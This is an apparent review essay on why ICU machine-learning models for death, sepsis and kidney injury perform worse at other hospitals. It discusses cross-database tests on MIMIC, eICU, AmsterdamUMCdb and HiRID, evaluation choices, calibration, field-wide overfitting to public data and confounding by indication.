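|---|---|---|
| Patients with high potassium | 100 | 100 |
| Treated within the hour | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths among them | 8 | 19 |
| Other patients | 900 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 90 | 90 |

A model trained at hospital A predicts an 8% risk of death for patients with high potassium and 10% for everyone else. It has learned that a dangerous condition goes with a slightly lower risk, which is correct for hospital A's patients. At hospital B, 19% of patients with high potassium die, but the model still ranks them as the safest. Its overall error looks small, since it predicts 98 deaths and 109 occur. Scaling all the risks up to match hospital B's average gives 8.9% for patients with high potassium and 11.1% for the others, which leaves the order wrong.

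More data from hospital A would not help. Nobody there with high potassium waited for treatment, so its records contain no information about the 30%. Hospital B's records do include patients who waited, but those patients may differ in other ways from the ones who did not wait, which makes it hard to learn from records how well a treatment works.

Treatment also changes the features. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so a normal reading may mean that a patient is well or that the drug is working. Staff used these drugs far more often in Amsterdam than in the eICU hospitals. In eICU, normal readings would therefore come mostly from patients who did not need the drugs, and a model trained on them would probably be too optimistic about many patients in Amsterdam. Adding the drug as a feature helps only if the hospitals start it at about the same point.

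There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. In *State-Dependent Parameter Relevance in Intensive Care*, Basilakis and Dünser used MIMIC-IV to test a risk score that compares patients with others who received the same treatment. Its AUROC was 0.37 for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They suggest that standard insulin protocols, which their measurements do not capture, determine these patients' outcomes. But a score without useful information should have an AUROC near 0.5, so something else must have lowered it, possibly chance, since the group contained only about 420 people. They also had data from only one hospital and could not check whether a different protocol would change the result.

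The potassium model could harm patients even at hospital A. If the unit became busy and staff began to see patients in order of predicted risk, those with high potassium would wait because they have the lowest scores. If half of them waited too long, 19 would die instead of 8.

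## How much worse do models perform at other hospitals?

Most models do worse at other hospitals, as expected if they have learned one hospital's testing habits, coding and treatment. In published tests, the AUROC typically falls by 0.04 or 0.05, but some models lose nothing and a few do little better than guessing. The drop also depends on how testers score the model, and a modest fall in AUROC can mean a large rise in false alarms.

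### The average of the published tests

The widest evidence comes from a systematic review by Rockenschaub and colleagues. Of the 572 ICU prediction studies they found, only 84 (15%) tested the model on a hospital whose data was not used in training. That share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

The reviewers compared the AUROC on held-out patients from the development data with the AUROC at the new hospital in the 82 studies that reported both. On average, it fell by 0.037 at the new hospital, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true average) of 0.027 to 0.052. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a model with an AUROC of 0.85 is 0.35 better than guessing, and a fall of 0.037 removes about a tenth of that advantage.

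Changes in AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more variation than chance would produce. A loss of 0.391 would make a model with an AUROC of 0.89 no better than random guessing. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The median loss must therefore be close to 0.05, which is larger than the average loss, probably because the reviewers' averaging method gives little weight to extreme results, and these were mostly losses.

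The reviewers found no sign that models predicting death transfer better than models predicting sepsis or kidney injury, even though hospitals largely agree on what a death is. The two groups differed by 0.003, with an interval of −0.025 to 0.019. Differences in patients, treatment and recording apparently still reduce a model's performance when the outcome is clearly defined.

A hospital that adopts a published model cannot count on losing only 0.037. Researchers who test a model elsewhere may have designed it to transfer, as the reviewers point out, so the 488 untested models could lose more. The average is also biased in the other direction, because when a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers took the one with the best internal result. That result is usually partly luck, so it would probably fall a little in any second test, even at the same hospital. Since 70 of the 84 studies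 used MIMIC or eICU, the average mostly reflects American patients.

### The same models on four databases

Published studies differ in their outcomes, features and methods as well as in their hospitals. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, kept everything except the hospitals as constant as the data allowed. They used 334,812 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID, and gave every model the same 52 features, mainly vital signs and blood tests, with no drugs or diagnoses. For each database, they trained neural networks to predict death in the ICU (once, after 24 hours), and kidney injury and sepsis (every hour, for the next six hours). They then ran each network unchanged on the other three databases.

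On held-out patients from the training database, the AUROC was 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury, and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. On other databases, it fell by as much as 0.200.

The preprint, *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), gives results for every pair of databases, though its figures differ somewhat from the published ones. The table shows the results for one type of model, the temporal convolutional network, which reads a patient's hourly values as a sequence. In cells with two numbers, the first is the AUROC of the model trained on MIMIC-IV and the second is the AUROC of a model trained on that column's database.

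| Outcome | MIMIC-IV | eICU | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | 0.873 | 0.828 / 0.853 | 0.810 / 0.848 | 0.808 / 0.839 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.888 | 0.843 / 0.891 | 0.907 / 0.887 | 0.689 / 0.824 |
| Sepsis | 0.824 | 0.716 / 0.753 | 0.728 / 0.780 | 0.752 / 0.795 |

The Boston sepsis model's AUROC was 0.072 to 0.108 lower on the other databases than in Boston, but 0.037 to 0.052 lower than that of models trained on those databases' own patients. About half of the drop would therefore have affected a local model too, because those patients (or their sepsis labels) were harder to predict. A hospital deciding whether to import a model or build one needs the gap between the two numbers in a cell, and the drop from the development hospital's AUROC is a poor substitute for it.

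Comparing a model with one trained locally can also reveal a loss that the first model's AUROC alone does not show. The eICU sepsis model seemed to hold up on MIMIC-IV, with an AUROC of 0.769, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824, which is 0.055 higher.

Some models performed about as well on data from other hospitals as on their own. The eICU model for death had an AUROC of 0.853 on eICU and 0.846 on MIMIC-IV. The eICU model for kidney injury scored 0.891 on eICU and 0.889 on AmsterdamUMCdb. The MIMIC-IV model for kidney injury did better on AmsterdamUMCdb than on MIMIC-IV, and it also outperformed the model trained on AmsterdamUMCdb. The Amsterdam model probably had too little training data, since AmsterdamUMCdb has 3,776 stays with kidney injury and MIMIC-IV has 27,509.

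Models for kidney injury also had some of the worst results. Those trained on the other three databases scored between 0.640 and 0.715 on HiRID, while a model trained on HiRID itself scored 0.824. The HiRID model scored about 0.64 on both American databases. Because models did poorly when moved either to or from HiRID, a likely cause is that HiRID stores urine output differently from the other databases.

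Sepsis models transferred much better from the American databases to the European ones than in the other direction. The Amsterdam and HiRID models scored 0.780 and 0.795 on their own patients but 0.582 and 0.625 on eICU, not far above guessing. One reason may be that the European patients were sicker. The European databases also contained fewer sepsis cases (764 and 1,986, compared with 3,730 in MIMIC-IV and 5,835 in eICU), but the smaller number of cases can't be the whole explanation, because the same models did well on their own patients.

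The performance lost between two hospitals depends on the model. The Boston model for death lost 0.063 in Amsterdam in the table above. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) describes another model for ICU deaths, also trained on MIMIC-IV, that performed no better than chance in Amsterdam when used unchanged. It did well on eICU and HiRID. After retraining from the Boston weights, its AUROC was 0.955 or higher on every database, but these figures are for the last 48 hours of each stay, when a coming death is much easier to predict.

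The same developers also predicted when patients would leave the ICU. On every database, training a new model on local data worked at least as well as reusing the Boston one. They suggest that the time of discharge depends more on how a hospital organises its work than on the patient's physiology.

### A Boston sepsis model in Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports a larger fall than any in the sepsis row of the table. A team in Berlin ran the temporal convolutional networks that Rockenschaub and colleagues had trained on MIMIC-IV, without adjustment, on 40,132 admissions to eight ICUs of the city's Charité university hospital between 2012 and 2021. The AUROC was 0.84 on held-out Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

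The team also trained simpler logistic regression models. The networks beat them in every test in Boston, but in Berlin the simpler models came close and sometimes did better. This fits the finding in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* that complex models tend to overfit to local patterns.

#### Three ways to score the same model

A sepsis model scores each patient every hour, but the AUROC compares patients with and without sepsis, so testers have to decide which scores to use. The 64-year-old man from the car crash developed sepsis at hour 30, so if the model should warn up to six hours ahead, his warning window starts at hour 24.

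- **Continuous evaluation** uses every hourly score before onset. His scores from hours 24 to 29 should be high, and his earlier ones should be low.
- **Peak score evaluation** uses only the highest score he had before onset.
- **Fixed horizon evaluation** uses only his score at hour 24, six hours before onset.

Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset time, so testers must decide where to end their records. Suppose a woman stays in the ICU for 100 hours without sepsis. The simplest choice is to end her record at discharge. Fixed horizon evaluation then uses her score at hour 94, when she is nearly well enough to leave and easy to tell apart from a man about to develop sepsis. In onset matching, testers instead pair her at random with a sepsis patient whose onset came no later than the end of her stay, and end her record at that patient's onset time. If they pair her with the man from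 the car crash, they use her score at hour 24.

Matching the length of time over which patients with and without sepsis are scored is especially important for peak scores, because a longer stay gives more chances of a high score. Suppose a stable patient has a 2% chance each hour of crossing the alarm threshold by accident, and that the hours are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38%, over 24 hours and 87% over 100 hours. Without matching, patients without sepsis who stay longer than the sepsis patients did before onset are more likely to have a false alarm.

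| Scheme | Berlin AUROC without matching | Change with matching, Berlin | Change with matching, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.67 | almost none | −0.06 |
| Peak score | about 0.67 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Fixed horizon | 0.61 | almost none | −0.14 |

The same model therefore scored anywhere from 0.61 to about 0.75 on the same Berlin patients, a range of 0.14, which is nearly as large as the 0.17 drop between Boston and Berlin. Comparing two published AUROCs for sepsis models shows little unless the testers used the same scheme.

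The Berlin team prefers continuous evaluation without matching, because staff watch patients until discharge. This is reasonable for a system that runs every hour, but it also raises a model's score for recognising patients who staff already know are about to go home.

#### Where the fall came from

Onset matching reduced the difference between Boston and Berlin from 0.17 to 0.11, so about a third of it came from counting those easy hours in the other patients' stays.

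The timing of sepsis may explain why this helped the model only in Boston. The median recorded stay was 0.8 days for sepsis patients and 1.7 days for other patients in Boston, compared with 2.0 and 1.0 days in Berlin. The recorded stays of sepsis patients in Boston must end near the onset of sepsis, because 74% of those patients had at least three days of antibiotics. If the Berlin records end there too, sepsis typically began on the first day in Boston and about a day later in Berlin. A model could then do well in Boston partly by giving higher scores early in the stay, which would not work in Berlin. Consistent with this, when the team extended the horizon towards 100 hours, the AUROC dropped to about chance level in Berlin but stayed well above it in Boston. The team suggests that the model may have learned patterns specific to Boston, or general signs of illness that have little to do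 with sepsis.

The definition of sepsis also differed. Berlin's data contained no cultures, so the team inferred an infection whenever a patient received antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for three days or more. Of the patients with such a course of antibiotics, 77% counted as having sepsis in Berlin, compared with 44% in Boston, where the definition also required a culture. Some of the Berlin cases may therefore not have counted as sepsis under Boston's definition.

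A rough limit on this effect comes from MIMIC-III, which has the data for both kinds of rule. Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, compared the usual rule for suspected infection with one that needs only repeated antibiotics. The overlap was 0.69, meaning that of all the cases that either rule identified, 69% met both. If the two rules identify equally many cases, about 18% of the cases under one rule don't meet the other. Suppose that the model ranks the other 82% of Berlin's cases as well as it ranked Boston's, and these 18% no better than chance. The AUROC would then be

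0.82 × 0.84 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.78

which is a fall of 0.06. The antibiotic rule in Berlin was stricter than the one in this comparison, so the true effect could be somewhat different, but the rule is unlikely to explain most of the fall. In the four-database experiment, the Boston sepsis model also lost less on HiRID, which has no cultures, than in Amsterdam, which does.

Patients in Berlin also received vasopressors more often than patients in Boston (43% and 13%), even among those without sepsis (38% and 12%). The model therefore had to distinguish sepsis from other serious illness far more often in Berlin. The patients' age and sex were almost the same in the two cities, as was the share on a ventilator (35% and 33%).

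The team reports no model trained on Berlin's own patients, so nobody can say exactly how much harder these patients were to predict. Local sepsis models in the other databases scored between 0.03 and 0.07 below the Boston model's result in Boston, a gap that reflects both the patients and the labels. If Berlin is similar, and the hours before discharge account for another 0.06 of the fall, the remaining 0.04 to 0.08 would come from using Boston's weights instead of local ones. This is close to the gap of 0.037 to 0.052 between imported and local models in the table above. The calculation is only approximate because these shares may overlap.

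Some of the remaining loss may come from the pattern of missing values, since the networks received an indicator for each one. The Berlin team suggests this cause but did not test the model without the indicators.

### Sepsis prediction across three countries

Moor and colleagues gave their models a better chance of transferring to other hospitals. They left antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors out of the inputs so that a model could not detect sepsis just from its treatment. For each test database, they also ran the models trained on each of the other databases and used the highest score at each hour.

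The data came from 156,309 ICU stays in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, of which 17.1% involved sepsis. The main comparison covers four databases, MIMIC-III, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID. Each patient could trigger only one alarm, in the first hour that the score crossed the threshold. The results below use a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases.

| | Same database | Other databases |
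|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 39.3% | 29.3% |
| Median warning time before onset | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

The AUROC fell by 0.086, about twice the average in the review. The loss of warning time may matter more to doctors. Half of the correct alarms came less than two hours before onset, which leaves little time to examine a patient, take cultures and start antibiotics. Moor and colleagues published a later version of this work as *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites*.

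A hospital that looked only at the average published result would expect a much higher AUROC than Berlin's 0.67. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies, most of them on stored records, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.913. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the AUROC of a comparable model in a new setting would fall, ran from 0.660 to 0.983, a range that includes Berlin's result. The pooled figure describes how well the models did where researchers happened to test them, often on the development hospital's own patients, and several of the studies share MIMIC patients.

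### What the AUROC leaves out

Doctors who see an alarm want to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, sensitivity is the share of them that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients that it correctly leaves alone, then

predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

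Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% at two hospitals. At the first, 10% of patients develop sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, the model flags 80 of the 100 with sepsis and 135 of the 900 without it, so 80 of its 215 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 37%. At the second, only 5% develop sepsis. The model flags 40 of the 50 with sepsis and about 142 of the 950 without it, so its positive predictive value drops to 22%. Its AUROC can be identical at both hospitals because it ranks patients equally well at each.

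Moor and colleagues calculated the share of correct alarms for a sepsis rate of 17%, but the rate was only about 5% under the stricter definition that Rockenschaub and colleagues used. The shares Moor and colleagues reported, 39.3% on the same database and 29.3% on others, imply specificities of about 75% and 60%. If the sepsis rate were 5% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only 14% of alarms would be correct on the same database and 10% on others.

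At a threshold that caught 80% of cases, the model raised 0.25 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin. Every hourly score above the threshold counted as an alarm, so the model wrongly flagged these patients in Berlin more than half the time. For 20 patients without sepsis, that is 264 false alarms a day in Berlin, compared with 120 in Boston. The rates for patients who did develop sepsis were similar in the two cities (0.70 in Boston and 0.74 in Berlin), so almost all the extra alarms in Berlin were false.

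Hospitals would not normally let an alarm repeat every hour. When the team silenced a patient's alarms for four hours after each one, the rate for patients without sepsis fell to 0.06 per patient per hour in Boston and 0.14 in Berlin, or about 29 and 67 false alarms a day for the same 20 patients. That is more manageable, but Berlin still has more than twice as many as Boston.

In their review, Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 sepsis prediction competition run by PhysioNet, in which the AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. But the organisers also used a score that rewarded alarms between 12 hours before and 3 hours after the onset of sepsis, and on that score the predictions at the new hospital did worse than making no predictions.

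A model that ranks patients well at a new hospital can still be poorly calibrated there. The sepsis rate was 5.6% in the Boston data and 10.3% in the Berlin data. A model that gave Berlin's patients the same average risk as Boston's would predict about 2,200 cases among the 40,132 Berlin admissions, but 4,134 occurred. In the four-database experiment, the errors were often in the opposite direction. Models trained on three of the databases often overestimated the risks of patients in the fourth, even when they ranked them well.

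The Berlin team describes the model's predicted risks in Berlin as reasonably calibrated after recalibration on Berlin's own patients. The evidence is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis), which was between 0.04 and 0.09 depending on the evaluation scheme. Lower is better, but a low score is easy to get when the outcome is rare. If 10.3% of patients have sepsis, a model that gives every patient a risk of 10.3% has a Brier score of 0.103 × 0.897, or 0.092. It is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot distinguish one patient from another.

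## What does a good result on a second public database prove?

Much of the evidence on how models perform at new hospitals comes from the same two databases. Usually, a team trains a model on MIMIC-IV, tests it on eICU and reports the eICU AUROC as external validation, or does the reverse. Of the 84 externally tested studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed, 38 used a version of MIMIC to build the model, 20 to test it and 9 for both. For eICU, the numbers were 14, 28 and 7. Seventy studies used at least one of the two, and 36 used no other data. Only 14 studies used neither, too few for the reviewers to check whether results depend on the choice of database.

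### What the usual design establishes

A good result on eICU shows that a model does not depend entirely on habits peculiar to Boston. A bad result can expose a fault that tests in Boston would barely show. For example, an early version of Uddin and colleagues' graph-based model had an AUROC of 0.846 on Boston patients from 2020 to 2022, compared with 0.903 for gradient boosting. On eICU the gap doubled, to 0.699 against 0.819. The early version's input did not identify each measurement, so the model could distinguish a heart rate from an oxygen level only by the size of the number. When the team gave each measurement its own identity and scale, the AUROC rose to 0.896 in Boston and 0.809 on eICU.

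A good result proves less than a bad one because MIMIC-IV and eICU have so much in common. The test can reveal only faults that depend on a difference between the two sets of hospitals. Both databases are American, and eICU's data, from 2014 and 2015, fall within the period MIMIC-IV covers. All of eICU's hospitals subscribed to one company's telehealth service. A model that relies on American admission practice, or on treatments that were standard in 2015, could pass the test and still fail in Amsterdam, or in Boston today.

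The age of the data matters most for calibration. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. In British and Irish hospitals in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so checking only how well it ranked patients by risk would have missed the problem.

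A test on eICU can also make a model look worse than it is. Staff recorded a Glasgow Coma Scale score for 99% of the Boston patients in Uddin and colleagues' study but only 65% of those in eICU. The model's AUROC was 0.852 for eICU patients who had a score and 0.775 for those who did not. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the model might do better in a hospital that records the score for everyone than it did on eICU overall.

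### Tests that are less external than they look

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital, and both contain its ICU admissions from 2008 to 2012, yet some teams count MIMIC-III as an external test of a model built on MIMIC-IV. Researchers cannot match the patients who appear in both, because the MIMIC-IV team gave every patient a new number. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022) is a version of MIMIC-III without the patients who are also in MIMIC-IV. It leaves out 6,636 people from the earlier years because they came back to the hospital later. Only survivors can come back, so the remaining patients have a higher death rate.

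Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients*, built a model to predict sepsis in patients after surgery to remove a blood clot from inside the skull. They trained it on 70% of their MIMIC-IV patients and tested it on the remaining 30% and on three other groups, which they call external validation cohorts.

| Patients | Number | Developed sepsis | Had diabetes | AUROC |
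|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1,026 | 50% | 24% | 0.794 (on 307 held-out patients) |
| MIMIC-III | 221 | 29% | 3% | 0.820 |
| eICU | 302 | 25% | 7% | 0.837 |
| A hospital in Jiangsu, China | 180 | 32% | 23% | 0.796 |

Their methods section describes no step to remove the shared patients from MIMIC-III. If the 221 were spread evenly over its twelve years, more than a third would also be in MIMIC-IV, and about a quarter would have been in the training set. The table also shows an eightfold difference in the share of patients with diabetes between the two databases. That is implausible for overlapping periods at one hospital, so the team's searches of the diagnosis codes probably worked differently in each database. The sepsis rates may differ for a similar reason. The Jiangsu result is the only one from outside the public databases, and it is based on 57 patients with sepsis. A common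 approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at about 0.72 to 0.87.

A test on a second database is also weaker when that database lacks some of the model's inputs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, trained a model to predict acute kidney injury on patients of a university hospital in Qingdao, China. It had an AUROC of 0.953 on held-out patients there. MIMIC-IV did not contain all of its features, so the team retrained the model on the shared features, and that version had an AUROC of 0.859 on MIMIC-IV. This result gives some evidence to a hospital that installs the reduced model. But nobody has tested the original model outside Qingdao, and the difference between the two AUROCs combines the effect of a new hospital with the effect of losing features.

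Xu and colleagues also had 40,960 eligible patients in MIMIC-IV but based their main result on the 3,850 who were missing at most four of the features, which excluded about nine in ten. Looser limits on missing features gave similar AUROCs, although the strictest limit gave the highest.

### How a whole field can fit itself to the same patients

A public database's test patients are unseen only until the first results on them are published. Suppose 20 teams each publish a model with a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance features of the shared test patients move each measured value up or down with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model will appear to score about 0.819. With 100 teams, it will appear to score 0.825. On new patients, the best-scoring model would be expected to score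 0.80. Other teams then copy its features and settings, so their models start from choices that suited those particular test patients. This can happen even if each paper kept its test data strictly apart from its training data.

Luck can inflate a result more when the test set is small. On all 54,696 eICU stays that Uddin and colleagues used, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.804 to 0.813, so luck can add very little. On the 302 eICU patients of Yu and colleagues, the standard error is about 0.03, so a model could easily come out on top by luck. A larger test set does not prevent the other kind of fitting, in which researchers end up choosing methods that suit a database's permanent quirks. After years of papers on eICU, the methods still in use will be ones that cope well with eICU's particular gaps in the data.

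Both kinds of selection also happen within single papers. Yu and colleagues compared six algorithms and chose the final one partly for its consistency across the external cohorts, so they used the same cohorts to select the model and to test it. Uddin and colleagues openly report that they designed their improved version after the first had scored worse than simpler models, and then tested it on the same patients. Its gain of 0.11 on eICU is too large to come from luck alone, but it needs confirming on patients the team had not used before.

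The problem is hard to measure for a whole field, but the conditions for it exist. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 studies, 36 of which built their models on a version of MIMIC. Only 18 of the 84 had any external validation, and 8 of those relied mainly on public critical care databases. Private test data would help, and the MIMIC-IV team has withheld some patients for this purpose, but they come from the same hospital as the rest.

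### One test is one draw from many hospitals

A model's AUROC can vary between hospitals much more than the narrow confidence interval around an eICU result suggests. The interval from 0.804 to 0.813 describes the average over all of the database's patients. Uddin and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for the 115 hospitals with enough stays and deaths. It was between 0.776 and 0.858 in half of them and below 0.776 in a quarter.

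A hospital considering the model needs a prediction interval, which estimates where the result at one new hospital would fall:

m ± 1.96 × √(τ² + s²)

Here m is the average AUROC, s is the standard error of that average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROC across hospitals. More patients make s smaller but do not change τ.

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, provide the figures for a rough estimate of τ. They trained a logistic regression at each of the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays, using 14 facts from the patient's first day. They tested each model on 1,631 stays from each of the other nine hospitals. The median AUROC was 0.801, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.777 and 0.832. If the results are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.040.

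Part of that spread is chance. With death rates of 6 or 7%, a sample of 1,631 stays contains about 100 deaths, which gives a standard error of about 0.026. Subtracting the variances leaves √(0.040² − 0.026²), so τ is about 0.03. The prediction interval for a new hospital then runs from about 0.74 to 0.86, roughly thirteen times as wide as the confidence interval above. (The models differ, and results that share a hospital are not independent, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

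A paper's result can therefore depend on which hospitals it uses. Across all pairs, the median AUROC was 0.018 lower at the new hospital. In a quarter of the pairs it fell by more than 0.065, and in another quarter it rose by more than 0.032. For models trained at the hospital with the most stays, the median fall was 0.087. A team with access to only one other hospital could have published any of these results in good faith. Testing an eICU model on MIMIC-IV has the same limitation, because all 65,000 patients come from one Boston hospital.

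Calibration also varied. Singh and colleagues measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. The median slope was 0.853, and the middle half ranged from 0.725 to 0.983. Uddin and colleagues found a slope of 0.72 on eICU, even after recalibrating on Boston patients. If a model with that slope is right about patients with a predicted risk of 12%, patients with a predicted risk of 60% would have an actual risk of 43%, and those with a predicted risk of 2% would have an actual risk of 3.4%.

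The average can also hide unequal errors. Singh and colleagues compared how often the models missed deaths among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, and among all other patients. The two rates typically differed by about 9 percentage points, but which group had the higher rate varied. The AUROC and calibration slope did not predict where these differences would occur. When the team pooled hospitals into four regions, the AUROC and slope varied much less, partly because each model was trained on data from several hospitals. The gap between the groups shrank but did not disappear.

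Averages over many hospitals are even more misleading about the number of deaths. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained one model on half of 46 eICU hospitals and tested it at each of the others. Its AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, one hospital had 56 and another had 143. The study included hospitals with as few as 500 stays, so chance probably widened the range, but the model's risk estimates would be seriously wrong at a hospital with a result at either end.

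Large combined databases make this kind of analysis possible, as Riley, Ensor and colleagues pointed out in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016), but researchers seldom do it. According to *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, teams that build models on health records from many hospitals rarely allow for differences between the hospitals.

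### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated", because patients and the way staff measure things differ between places and change over time. A single external test therefore shows only how a model performed in one place during one period.

One clear example is a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19. Other researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. On average, 65 deaths occurred for every 100 the model predicted, but the prediction interval for a new group ran from 23 to 189. A team that tested the model in only one place might have concluded that it greatly overestimated the risk of death, or that it underestimated deaths by almost half.

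Van Calster and colleagues object to journals that require every new model to come with an external validation. Researchers may then be tempted to try several databases and report only the one that gave a good result. This is easy with public databases, since a team with access to MIMIC-IV and eICU can test a model on either in an afternoon. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. None of the three external cohorts of Yu and colleagues had more than 77 such cases.

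One objection to Van Calster and colleagues' argument is that doctors have to decide which tools to trust even though no finding in medicine is certain to hold in the next hospital. They accept part of this, saying that good results from dozens of varied, recent settings, with little difference between them, would be reassuring, though no guarantee. Their argument is strongest against using "validated" as a yes-or-no label. A statement such as "in 115 American hospitals, the AUROC was above 0.776 in three quarters" is more useful to a hospital, which can then ask whether it resembles the quarter with lower AUROCs. Whatever the earlier results, they recommend a local test before use.

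### What shared databases are good for

Unlike private collections, public databases let anyone check the work. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, followed the written rules of 28 published studies that had used MIMIC to predict death, and tried to rebuild the patient groups for their 38 experiments. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the paper reported 10,202 patients, but its written rules gave 21,969. Only 3 of the 28 studies had published their code.

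They then trained two standard models on each group, with a simple set of features and no tuning. Logistic regression did as well as or better than the best published model in 64% of the experiments, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. The groups did not match exactly, and some of the original papers had aims other than predicting death. Even so, many of the more elaborate methods probably gained little or nothing. If the 28 studies had used private records, nobody outside those hospitals could have found this out.

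Shared data also let researchers correct their own work. In an earlier version, Uddin and colleagues reported that a special way of passing information through the graph improved predictions. They later found that the model had access to the total length of the ICU stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. They had also compared it with a badly built logistic regression, which had an AUROC of 0.769, while a properly built one reached about 0.887 on later patients. With the leak removed and each measurement identified, the special method made almost no difference. Their code is public, so others can repeat each step.

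Comparisons across public databases can also predict how a model will perform at other hospitals. The Boston sepsis model that lost accuracy in Amsterdam and Bern later lost accuracy at the Charité in Berlin too, whose records are in none of the four databases. Researchers can also use the eICU database to test whether a hospital should import a model or build its own. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann held back one large hospital's data and compared a model trained on other hospitals with one trained only on local patients. The imported model had an AUROC of 0.849, while the local one began at 0.614 and had reached only 0.796 after training on 2,400 patients.

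The same openness brings in weak work. In *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets*, a *PLOS Medicine* editorial, Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) support research on open data but warn of a growing number of analyses without robust or new findings. MIMIC is part of this trend. Spick and colleagues flagged it and eight of the 35 other health data sources they examined for rapid growth in papers and formulaic titles. Papers using these nine sources totalled 23,005 that year, about 11,600 more than expected. The number of papers on eICU has grown by a factor of 1.7 since 2022 but stayed within the forecast range. HiRID had too few papers for a forecast.

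Spick and colleagues cannot distinguish paper mills from individuals who write quickly with the help of language models. They suggest that some open datasets should require an application and a research plan registered in advance. MIMIC already restricts access to approved users, and the number of papers rose anyway, so the plan is probably more useful than the application. A registered plan would also make it harder to try several test databases and report only the best result.

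## Can treatment advice be learned from one hospital's records?

Researchers can check a predicted risk of death by looking up who died. Treatment advice is harder to check because the records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. They don't show, for example, whether a patient with pneumonia would have done better on a higher dose. Several teams have nevertheless used MIMIC to work out which doses doctors should give.

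### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often, so a treatment can look more harmful in the records than it is. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients are in shock, half of them mildly and half severely. A drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 8% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

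| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 8 | 400 | 40 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug prevents a fifth of deaths, yet treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated ones because severe patients are more likely to receive it. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each patient as 1 divided by their chance of receiving the treatment they got. Mild patients have a 20% chance of receiving the drug, so each treated mild patient counts as 5 people. Severe patients have an 80% chance, so each treated severe patient counts as 1.25. The weighted death rates are 24% with the drug and 30% without it, which matches the drug's true effect.

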